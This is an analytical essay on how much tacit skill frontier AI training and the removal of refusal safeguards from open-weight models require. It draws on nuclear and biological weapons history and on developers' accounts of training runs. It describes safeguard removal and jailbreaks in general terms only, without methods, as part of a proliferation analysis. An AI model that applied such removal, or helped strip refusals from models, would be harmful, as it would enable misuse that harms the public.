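# How Much Tacit Skill Frontier AI Training and Safeguard Removal Require

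## What tacit knowledge is, and what the two tasks involve

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that documents alone do not pass on. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Historians and sociologists have used it to explain why some technologies spread slowly even after their principles become public. Nuclear and biological weapons are the best-known cases.

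The same question arises for two tasks in artificial intelligence (AI), frontier training and safeguard removal. Frontier training means building a model about as capable as the best at the time. Safeguard removal means altering a publicly downloadable model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

If frontier training depends on scarce skill, a rich company or government can buy the chips, read every published paper and still fail until it hires people who have done the work before. If the skill is common, or has been built into free software, money is enough. Safeguard removal means stripping out the refusals that a developer trained into a model before publishing it. Few people will manage this if it takes rare skill, but anyone who tries can do it if it takes little.

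The answer to each question can be a matter of degree. Dennis judged in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a nuclear weapons programme, but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. Delay and cost are the sensible things to look for in AI too.

### Knowing more than one can tell

A person can ride a bicycle without being able to say how, and even while holding a wrong theory of how it works. Polanyi started from cases like this in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), and wrote out the theory of balancing in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966). A cyclist who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer towards the side of the lean, on a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α. The curve widens with speed and tightens with lean, but nobody learns to ride from this rule.

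Polanyi summarised tacit knowledge in a line that Dennis quotes, "we can know more than we can tell", and he explained it in terms of attention. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on hundreds of small muscular acts without attending to them. A pianist who starts watching his own fingers can become unable to play. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student has to learn at the bedside what they look like in a patient, and Polanyi mentions students who struggle for weeks before they can see true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Teachers do pass such skills on, but part of what the pupil learns is something the teacher could not state and the pupil had to find by his own effort.

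He concluded from this that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in the tacit, because even a manual needs a reader who can apply it. That may be right as philosophy, but his example of the driving manual is more useful for a practical question. Someone who has never seen a car memorizes the manual, sits down at the wheel, tries to follow it, and after a while can drive. The skill came from combining the manual with a car and enough attempts, not from the manual alone. So it matters a great deal how many attempts a task takes and what each one costs.

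### Four things that share one name

Later writers used the term more broadly. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes a standard definition from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi: "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The sociologist Harry Collins likewise includes abilities that "cannot be, or have not been" set out. The words "has not been" admit much knowledge that someone could easily write down. The economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) objected to this looseness in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they argue that it is a common error to treat all unwritten knowledge as tacit, since people decide whether to write things down by weighing the cost against the benefit.

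It helps to keep four things apart.

Tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, is skill that cannot be explained in words that a reader can use, such as riding a bicycle.

Other knowledge stays unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down. For example, everyone in a household might know that the back door opens if you lift the handle while turning the key. A guest could learn this from a note on the door.

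Some knowledge is written down but kept secret, such as a restaurant's recipe for its best-selling sauce. Firms have good reason to keep such knowledge secret because, as Kimble notes, rivals can imitate knowledge once it is explicit. Secret knowledge and merely unwritten knowledge both count as undisclosed knowledge, since a memo, a leak or one frank conversation would be enough to pass either on.

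Finally, embedded knowledge is knowledge that toolmakers have built into equipment, software or other finished products so that users no longer need it. A home bread machine, for example, lets a person who cannot knead dough produce a loaf. Management writers have claimed that the machine captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. *The bread-making machine* (2007) describes a test of that claim, in which researchers made bread with and without the machine and compared what the human still had to do.

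That comparison is the right one because embedding seldom eliminates the need for skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and their staff still need training to use it, but they have much less to learn.

The DNA case also shows that knowledge can move from one category to another. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Scientists may talk to one another until what was not obvious becomes obvious, or come to understand their methods well enough to write down habits they had not noticed. The skill may also spread from person to person while staying tacit, or somebody may package the whole procedure in what Collins calls a "turnkey"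 form. Estimates of how much skill a task requires therefore go out of date, perhaps quickly in a fast-moving field.

### How researchers infer it

Tacit knowledge is not written down, so researchers have to infer it from expert judgement and from failed attempts to copy others' work.

The argument from expert judgement is that experienced people make good decisions they cannot reduce to rules, so their skill must be tacit. For example, American nuclear weapons designers insisted in interviews that their computer programs did not remove the need for human judgement (Mackenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*).

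Such testimony deserves weight, but it shows only that the experts cannot say what they are doing, and someone else might be able to. Polanyi relied on an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right syllables but could not identify them when asked, although the experimenters had the list. Polanyi granted that people can readily observe such details once somebody picks them out. Cowan and colleagues, as Kimble describes, add that a research group may know its reference works so well that nobody ever opens them, so a visitor who sees no document in use wrongly concludes that none exists. Experts may also say their skill cannot be put into words because they enjoy thinking they are irreplaceable.

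Failed replications seem to be stronger evidence of tacit knowledge. In these cases, a capable second group cannot reproduce a result from the published description, but succeeds after a visit from someone who has done it. Collins's study of sapphire is a clear example, and its details show that a failure can have many explanations.

The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal measures how slowly its ringing dies away after it is struck. A team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire. For about twenty years no Western laboratory came near that, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried. In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still failed to measure a high Q. He came back the following summer, and after another week of work they succeeded, for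 the first time in the West. One of the Glasgow scientists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the visits passed on was tacit in the strict sense. The Moscow team had published that the thread holding the crystal needed a film of grease, but no vocabulary exists for the right amount, so an experimenter had to judge it by eye. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. Much of the rest could have been written on a page, though papers do not usually mention such details. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of its chamber for two and a half hours before every run, and the visitor halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread.

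Other explanations involved the crystals rather than skill. Western scientists could not rule out that the Russians had better crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and the Russians apparently let them think so. The Glasgow group once spent three weeks trying twenty suspensions on a piece of sapphire the visitor had left behind before he told them that, according to the Moscow notebooks, it was a poor piece.

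A failed copy does not by itself reveal tacit knowledge. The copier may lack the tacit skill, a fact that the original team kept back, the right materials, or the money to keep trying, and an outsider cannot tell which. Success after a visit is also ambiguous, because a visitor brings unwritten facts and trade secrets along with the skill. The evidence for tacit knowledge is stronger when a copier fails despite having the full description, equivalent equipment and ample funds, but such cases are rare. A personal visit may not be the only route to success either, since Collins notes that an Australian group briefly reported its own independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire.

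The Glasgow group said that the main thing it had learned was patience. It used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, whereas the visitor would go on for days, changing things by tiny amounts. A physicist similarly told Collins that nobody would have had the patience to line up an early type of laser without already knowing it could work. Just knowing that something is possible therefore helps people copy it, even when the inventor withholds the method. Collins proposed that scientists also publish roughly how many attempts a result took, so that others know how long to persevere.

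### How developers make a large model

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and other output in response to a request. Each is built around a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations. The numbers that determine what those operations do are called the model's weights, or parameters. Training means finding good values for the weights automatically.

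Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much code, mathematics, conversation and other material to keep. Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest stage. The model predicts the next fragment of a word in a passage, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Repeating this over the whole collection gives the model grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning ability, because all of these help with prediction. Pretraining also uses most of the compute in a traditional training run, where compute means processing power, measured in operations or hours of chip time.

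A developer cannot afford to try every design at full size, so it first runs ablations, which are small training runs that each change one design choice to see its effect. Its researchers then have to judge whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one. They also have to notice when a large run is going wrong and decide whether to stop it. If frontier training depends on tacit skill, these decisions probably involve it, although it may be possible to write down how to make them.

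A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training uses examples of good answers, and scores for the model's own answers, to shape its reasoning, conversational style and refusals. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so refusal is a learned behavior rather than a separate filter outside the model.

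A trained model's weights are stored in a file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies. A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of the developer or another provider, and users send requests and receive answers. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and replace the model quickly. A user who wants a forbidden answer from a hosted model usually has to look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Safeguard removal instead alters the weights, so it applies to open-weight models.

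### Making a model and altering one

Frontier training produces a new model, while safeguard removal changes one that someone else has finished. A team that trains a model from scratch has to supply, hire, buy or rediscover everything the job requires. Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives the results of that work in the weights, which are, in the terms used above, embedded knowledge on a very large scale. To remove the safeguards, that person needs to know how to change one behaviour without damaging the rest, but doesn't need to know how the developer produced the model's abilities.

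Frontier training also has a moving target, so a team that needs two years to match today's best model will have matched an old one. Someone removing safeguards works on a downloaded file that doesn't change, and can take as long as they like. A large training run that fails wastes the chip time spent on it, while someone who ruins a copy of a published model can start again from a fresh one. An altered copy can also be shared, and the next user then needs no skill in altering models. Evidence that frontier training is hard to learn is therefore not evidence that safeguard removal is hard to learn.

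People usually hold one of three views on the barriers to training a frontier model. Some think skill is the main barrier, and that a newcomer with plenty of chips but no experienced staff would waste much of what it spent. Others think the main barrier is compute. They argue that the methods are in published papers and free software, or leak soon enough, so any competent team with enough chips could come close. A third group doubts that either barrier lasts. They say followers catch up within months of each advance because chips and methods improve, staff change jobs, and developers can train a new model on an existing one's outputs (distillation). This view is compatible with very high barriers at the frontier itself. A lead of some months may be worth a great deal to a company selling the best model, but much less to a government that hopes to keep a dangerous capability from others permanently.

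## What nuclear and biological weapons programmes showed

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that, contrary to the common view, nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". The physics will survive in libraries, but the skill of designing and building weapons lives in people, who lose it without practice and eventually die. If all the work stopped for about two generations, a later government would have drawings, reports and old computer programs but nobody who had ever done the job, and it would have to repeat much of the original learning. Archaeologists had to relearn a lost skill in a similar way when they taught themselves to make stone tools, and they still cannot be sure that their methods match those of Stone Age people.

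The argument depends on the claim that a capable group with good documents but no experienced people will struggle. This claim matters well beyond disarmament. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the history of wartime Los Alamos, in interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, and in the histories of other countries' programmes. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the full account in *Knowing Machines*.

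The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected a small job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once enough nuclear material was available. The first staffing plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and much of the growth came from engineering problems that the physicists had not thought of as problems. The physics of 1943 was therefore not enough to build the bomb. It is less clear whether the missing knowledge was tacit, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering might have filled some of the gap.

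Their interviews bear more directly on tacit skill. Designers in the late 1980s had powerful computers and programs of up to a million lines, but several still called their work an art. One had tried and failed to write a classified textbook on weapons design. The interviewees estimated that a recruit with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the whole country had between fifty and seventy experienced designers. Dennis also gives ten years as the time needed to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer.

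Some interviewees had a motive for stressing judgement, since they were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests and said they needed tests to check their judgement. But colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have liked to give the computer programs more credit. A bigger limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on very refined designs, where small changes can ruin the result. Simpler designs tolerate larger errors, so the interviews probably overstate how much judgement a beginner needs.

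### Copying from documents

Even with a stolen description of the American bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over the detailed account in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and his colleagues decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than finishing their own design. They had Stalin's full support, but the work took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. When Khariton asked for seventy people to staff his design centre, he was asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

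The team may have repeated the experiments because it lacked the skill to use the results, or because it did not trust a document that came from a spy. The four years also included building an entire nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated.

Britain had experienced scientists as well as documents. More than twenty had worked at Los Alamos, and after American law ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them helped compile a manual from memory. The British hoped this would spare them from repeating the project's work, but they still needed five years to build a bomb. The veterans knew what the finished weapon should be like, but none had worked on every part of it, and they could know what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952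 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Some of the delay was unrelated to tacit knowledge, because other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled workers.

The approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show no later programme beating the first one.

| Programme | Start and first test | What it had from earlier programmes |
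|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942, 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945, 1949 | A detailed stolen description, but nobody from Los Alamos on the design team |
| Britain | 1947, 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and the manual from memory |
| France | 1955, 1960 | Scientists with wartime experience of producing materials, but not of design |
| China | about 1955, 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but very little about design |
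| India | about 1964, 1974 | Uncertain |

These intervals cover more than the time needed to acquire a skill, because each country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon. The countries also differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long design takes. They also report that the first tests of all the overseas programmes seem to have worked, which fits badly with a strong version of their argument. If the missing skill were so hard to recreate, one would expect at least some of these countries to have failed in public at the first attempt.

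Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. It had enough material because it could draw on the national stock, and staff with the right clearances could read what Los Alamos had written. But its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed, and after one of them the tower that had held the device was still standing. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

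Dennis treats this as an excellent example of how little a group can do with files alone, because the two groups were in the same country and had access to the same secrets. But he also notes that Livermore wanted its weapons to be completely different from those of Los Alamos, so it used unfamiliar materials and methods. Its staff therefore failed at a different design from the one they had read about. Their failure is evidence that experience matters when a group tries something new, but it is little evidence of whether they could have copied an existing design.

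According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, so Pakistan, unusually, had both the design and the material. Dennis judges that this help did little to speed up the programme. American officials said that Pakistan needed several years to master part of the design, and one reportedly compared it to baking from a cookbook, where the first cake may still go wrong. The case is hard to interpret because the evidence comes from news reports and unnamed officials, and outsiders don't know how hard Pakistan was trying in those years.

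### How the skill travelled

The best evidence on how people pick up this kind of skill comes from a study of laser building. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, and *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories came to build their own. Neither money nor materials was an obstacle. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited a group with a working laser, telephoned it or taken on someone from it. Collins mapped twelve such links, four of which involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period.

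Many groups came home from a visit, built a laser that did not work, and had to go back or phone again. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

Some of the difficulty came from secrecy, where the missing knowledge was undisclosed rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

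But the experts also did not know which details mattered. A Canadian scientist realised only from long experience that another group's laser depended on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought insignificant. One source laboratory gave visitors the equations for a pair of curved metal electrodes and left them with the impression that the shapes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the two British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but they were competitors and did not have one.

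Physicists had seen much the same thing in the 1930s with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator from Berkeley. The Berkeley group published a great deal, but Dennis recounts that builders elsewhere often failed without one of its students, and that an outstanding experimenter in Washington hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure of success.

If skill travels with people, a state might acquire it by hiring foreign experts. Western governments worried about this after the Soviet Union collapsed, expecting unemployed weapons scientists to leave for states that wanted a bomb. Carrigan found that this exodus never happened. Successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists to learn abroad, usually in civilian laboratories. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at one American national laboratory, and one of them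 later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Dennis, writing six years after Carrigan, mentions an exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist whom Iran apparently brought in as an instructor.

France and China are difficult to reconcile with the idea that success needs experienced people, because both developed nuclear weapons without much contact with anyone who had designed one before. They did, however, know that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how the British test of 1952 undermined a French belief that only a superpower could build one, and how the Chinese test of 1964 did the same for poorer countries. Knowing which approaches had worked also let later programmes drop the others, and this information could be passed on in writing.

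### Buying the skill ready-made

By the 1980s a country could buy much of what Los Alamos had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat Iraq as a test of how much that helps, because international inspectors examined its nuclear weapons programme in unprecedented detail after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had money, a fairly large technical workforce and ample computing power. It had searched the open literature thoroughly and bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. After about fifteen years it still had no weapon, which one assessment attributed to a "lack of skilled personnel".

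Iraq was also set back in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor that was perhaps meant to supply its weapons material. This forced Iraq on to a harder route, and experts disagree about how close it was to a bomb by 1991. The case supports the modest claim that equipment is not enough without people who know how to use it. It does not show how much slower Iraq would have been without its purchases. Libya went further and tried to buy a complete weapons complex from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and points out that the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

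In other fields, tools have replaced most of the skill. This happened with the polymerase chain reaction, which once needed "golden hands", and with particle accelerators, which Dennis notes a factory can now buy. Both changes took decades of work, done openly by many customers and suppliers. Weapons equipment never had a market like that, which may partly explain why Iraq's purchases helped so little.

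### Biological weapons

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that biological weapons have been difficult, slow and expensive to develop, even though the raw materials are living things and the science is widely taught. She also argues that development has rarely given governments the results they expected, however much they spent. She interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programmes. Laboratory staff adapt written protocols as they go and rarely record the changes, so a protocol usually reaches another laboratory along with someone who can demonstrate it. Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, made a related argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013).

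Much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found concerns management. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss her account of the Soviet programme, in which rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy made people focus on following the correct procedure and led some to fake results. The American programme was low priority and poorly coordinated, and officials kept reorganising it. Groups like these would have trouble passing on any knowledge, written or not.

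Small programmes did no better than large ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, also tried to develop biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an earlier article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concluded that the cult and the small South African state programme ran into the same constraints as the large programmes. Secrecy added to their difficulties, because people hiding their work cannot share knowledge freely even among themselves. Most AI developers do not have this handicap, since they can advertise for staff and send them to conferences.

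Those who think the barrier is overstated can point to the Soviet Union, which, according to a defector, produced hundreds of tons of one agent despite its inefficiency. They can add that bad management may explain the failures elsewhere better than a lack of skill does. They can also argue that the history is out of date. Eden and colleagues note that a much easier method of editing genes appeared in 2012, when the book was nearly finished, and Eden asks whether its argument still holds. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it does. According to a summary of her views from George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, new technologies and AI do not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

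Both sides can cite the polymerase chain reaction as evidence, because the machine reduced the need for training but did not eliminate it. Historical cases cannot establish how far newer tools have reduced the need for tacit skill, because none of the programmes had those tools.

### A barrier or a delay

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that nuclear weapons knowledge is spread across many specialities rather than held by a small group of designers. He thinks this knowledge adapts when circumstances change and does not simply vanish. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that civilian nuclear power and conventional military work preserve many of the relevant skills, which gives his view some support. A country could lose all its designers and still have most of the people it needed to train new ones. If frontier AI training is similar, a newcomer may be able to get much of the expertise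 it lacks by hiring from neighbouring industries, without recruiting anyone from a leading developer.

More recent work on disarmament has adopted some of these ideas. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, writes of "unmaking" a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that includes tacit knowledge. He grants that a disarmed state would probably succeed in rearming if it made this a national priority, whatever the time, difficulty and cost.

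Dennis similarly concludes that missing skill is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He cites North Korea as proof of how hard it is to stop a determined state with the resources. He still thinks the delay is valuable because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work.

The delay may also shrink after the first success. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, four countries had followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb, and three of them had made that step faster than the Americans. A builder with low standards may also need less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi say their research does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. Likewise, an AI team might produce a model that falls well short of the world's best but is good enough for its purpose.

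### Three tests for AI

If tacit skill matters, teams that work only from published descriptions should fall short of the original developer's results, or take much longer and spend much more to match them. Given the Livermore case and the laser papers, we should check that the team was really trying to copy and that the description was complete, respectively. The team also needs enough chips, just as a weapons programme needs material.

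If tacit skill matters, groups with experienced staff should do better than equally rich groups without them. Counting famous hires is not enough to test this, because nuclear states mostly got their skill by sending their own people to learn. Hired engineers, like laboratory visitors, may also bring secrets, so a group's success after hiring them may not be due to skill alone.

If skill is becoming embedded in tools, people with less training should, over time, get the same result with less effort. Iraq's case shows why the evidence for this should be what buyers manage to do with a tool rather than what is for sale.

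The same questions apply to safeguard removal. Someone who has never altered a model might follow a published account, need an expert's help, or download a model whose safeguards have already been removed.

### Where weapons are a poor guide

Software can be copied exactly, whereas two weapons of the same design always differ a little, because batches of material vary, suppliers close, and workers fill gaps in the specifications in their own ways. Designers then have to judge whether the differences matter. MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast weapons with computer programs, which are much easier to copy than to write. A copied file of model weights is identical to the original, and so is a copied training program. But whoever has the training program still has to run it on their own machines and deal with what goes wrong there, so exact copying helps more with altering a finished model than with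 training a new one.

A training run also gives faster feedback than a weapons test. Nuclear tests were expensive and politically sensitive, and designers got few of them. The explosion destroyed the nearest instruments almost at once, leaving an overall result that several rival theories could explain. Livermore's first success came two years after its first failed test. A developer can monitor a training run as it happens and run hundreds of cheap ablations beforehand, so its staff should gain experience much sooner than a bomb designer could. But even a rich developer can afford only a few full-size runs, so any skill that appears only at full size may still take years to acquire.

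## What developers say about training large models

Developers have described their training runs in logbooks, guides and interviews. These accounts show where in a run people rely on judgement, and are the closest AI equivalent to MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers.

The most detailed recent account is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and makes free software for training them. The playbook describes how one team made SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a phone. The team complains that research papers present what worked but leave out the late-night debugging and many of the decisions. The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter will improve much faster than teams that train one every year.

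Skill that is tacit in the strict sense will be missing from a written guide, and the lessons that do appear were at most undisclosed and are now public. Authors also choose what to report. Hugging Face wants more people to train open models, OpenAI has commercial secrets to protect, and a team whose model failed outright has little reason to write a guide. These accounts are therefore better evidence of which decisions are hard than of how much skill remains unwritten.

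### Choosing what to test

The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations because reasoning alone often gave the wrong answer. Scientific papers, for instance, do little for small models and can even make them worse, though they look like excellent training text. The team also tried making code a quarter of the training text, as a published study had recommended, but the model's scores on English tests fell significantly, so the team settled on 10%. In earlier projects, it had tried automatic methods for choosing the mix of training text, and they did no better than careful manual trials.

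A newcomer could run the same kind of trial. The team's standard trial trained a 1-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on one machine with eight GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Deciding which trials to run is harder, because there are far more possible changes than anyone can test, and the changes affect one another. Hugging Face advises testing only changes that would serve the model's purpose or improve the training itself. This is sensible, but readers still have to guess which changes those are.

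A team also has to judge whether a result from a small model will hold at full size. The SmolLM3 team rules out anything that hurts a small model, but trusts a helpful change only after it works over a longer trial. Teams have to extrapolate further when the final model is bigger. The Chinese developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a model with 3 billion.

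Trial runs can be misleading even when they use the full-size model. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes an attempt to train a model with 80 billion parameters. The Argonne team used short runs to choose the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It then tried three methods of adjusting the weights, and with each one the calculation broke down within 14 steps. The method whose trial results had looked safest failed first, at step 5. One of the failed runs used about 6,100 machine-hours. On a much smaller model, a new method worked better than the standard one with 48 passages of text per step, but worse with 384.

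The SmolLM3 accounts show what all this testing costs. One GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Phase of SmolLM3's pretraining | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Ablations before the run | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Ablations during the run | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% |

Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, which is 58% as many as the main run and 37% of the total. These figures assume 15 days of ablations before the run. Hugging Face elsewhere gives 20 days, which would raise the percentages to 67% and 40%.

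This gives a rough estimate of how much compute undisclosed knowledge can save. A team that had the finished recipe and made no mistakes of its own would have saved a little over a third of the compute. The true saving would be larger, because the SmolLM3 team had already learned a lot from its previous model, SmolLM2, and the table leaves that out. But a rich newcomer without the recipe could afford the extra compute if it knew which experiments to run.

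The share of compute spent on exploration is probably higher at the frontier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that the company spends more compute on exploration than on training the final model. But some of that exploration is a search for entirely new methods, which a follower could wait for OpenAI to find.

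### The restart of SmolLM3

The main run trained the model on 11 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) using 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Within hours, the training speed dropped sharply.

The team suspected the hardware and found that the storage system was running out of space and removing data the run still needed. It copied the data to each machine, but the drops continued. It then reproduced them on each machine it tried alone, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops shrank when it shortened the planned run. They came from the program that feeds text to the model, which built an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The ablations had been too short to reveal this.

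The team swapped in the equivalent program from SmolLM2. The speed recovered, but the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, became noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, in which a program had not shuffled its text thoroughly, so it checked the replacement and found a similar fault. Of everything in the account, this recognition of a problem from past experience comes closest to tacit skill.

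After the relaunch, training went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the unfinished SmolLM3 with copies of SmolLM2 saved at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had nearly twice as many parameters and better data. Without the comparison, nothing would have looked wrong, because the loss was still falling and the test scores were still rising.

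The team had already tested every change it had made to the design and the data, which left only a few differences in the training software. The most obvious was that the software split each layer of the network between two GPUs, because SmolLM3 did not fit in one GPU's memory. To test whether the split was the problem, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size twice, once with the split and once without. The split version was consistently worse.

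A model's weights start out as random numbers. The team found that the software gave both GPUs the same starting point, or seed, for generating them, so the two halves of each layer began with related values when they should have been independent. The model could still learn, but less efficiently. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of code within a day of noticing the gap. It then repeated the comparison and ran two more checks for other hidden faults.

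It also decided to discard the trillion tokens of training it had already paid for and start again, because continuing would probably have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost. The rest of the month was fairly uneventful.

Anyone can follow this reasoning once it is written down, and none of it needed "golden hands". But a newcomer would have lacked the material the team reasoned from, which was saved copies of an earlier model, ablations that ruled out other causes, and the memory of an old bug. Some of this material is available from others, and Hugging Face suggests asking the developers of open models for copies saved during training. The team's experience did not prevent the fault. The team had never thought to test the split, because its 3-billion-parameter ablations had used it and their results had made sense.

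The knowledge has since become embedded. A developer who uses the corrected software avoids the problem without ever hearing of it.

### Faults that give no warning

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5, a very large model that it released in early 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a set of machine-made notes, with quotations, on a recorded discussion among members of the team. According to the notes, the team faced several problems that seemed unrelated and voted on the most likely cause. The true cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple function for adding up numbers, in a free software library that much of the field uses. It appeared only in a rare case that most users never encounter, but OpenAI's run did. Fixing the bug solved all the outstanding problems.

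Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the same discussion, adds that the bug silently produced wrong results. It also caused crashes, but only once in every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed them. The team members were some of the most experienced people in the field, yet their intuition about the cause was wrong. They found the cause because somebody read through the code and they refused to ignore a rare error, the same patience the Glasgow physicists had learned from their Russian visitor.

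*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (Patel, 2026) reports similar faults at three leading developers. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, heard about them from someone he does not name, and he introduces each with "rumor is" or "apparently". The companies may give different accounts.

The claim about Llama 4, a Meta model that disappointed many users, concerns a design that divides the network into sections called experts and sends each token to a few of them. During training, a developer can balance the work by assigning each expert the tokens that suit it best. Later words in a passage can then affect how the model processes earlier ones, which can't happen in use because the later words haven't been written yet. Patel heard that Google's Gemini 2 Pro had a related fault, in which overloaded experts skipped some of their tokens.

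The claim about the original GPT-4 concerns rounding. In a large run, many chips each compute small corrections to the weights, and the software adds these up. OpenAI apparently did this in a compact number format that keeps only about three significant digits. If a program uses such a format to add up 10,000 ones, the total eventually becomes so large that adding 1 rounds back to the same number, and the sum stops growing. Patel says this happens at 1,024, but in the standard version of the format it happens at 2,048, so the program would return about a fifth of the correct answer, with no error message.

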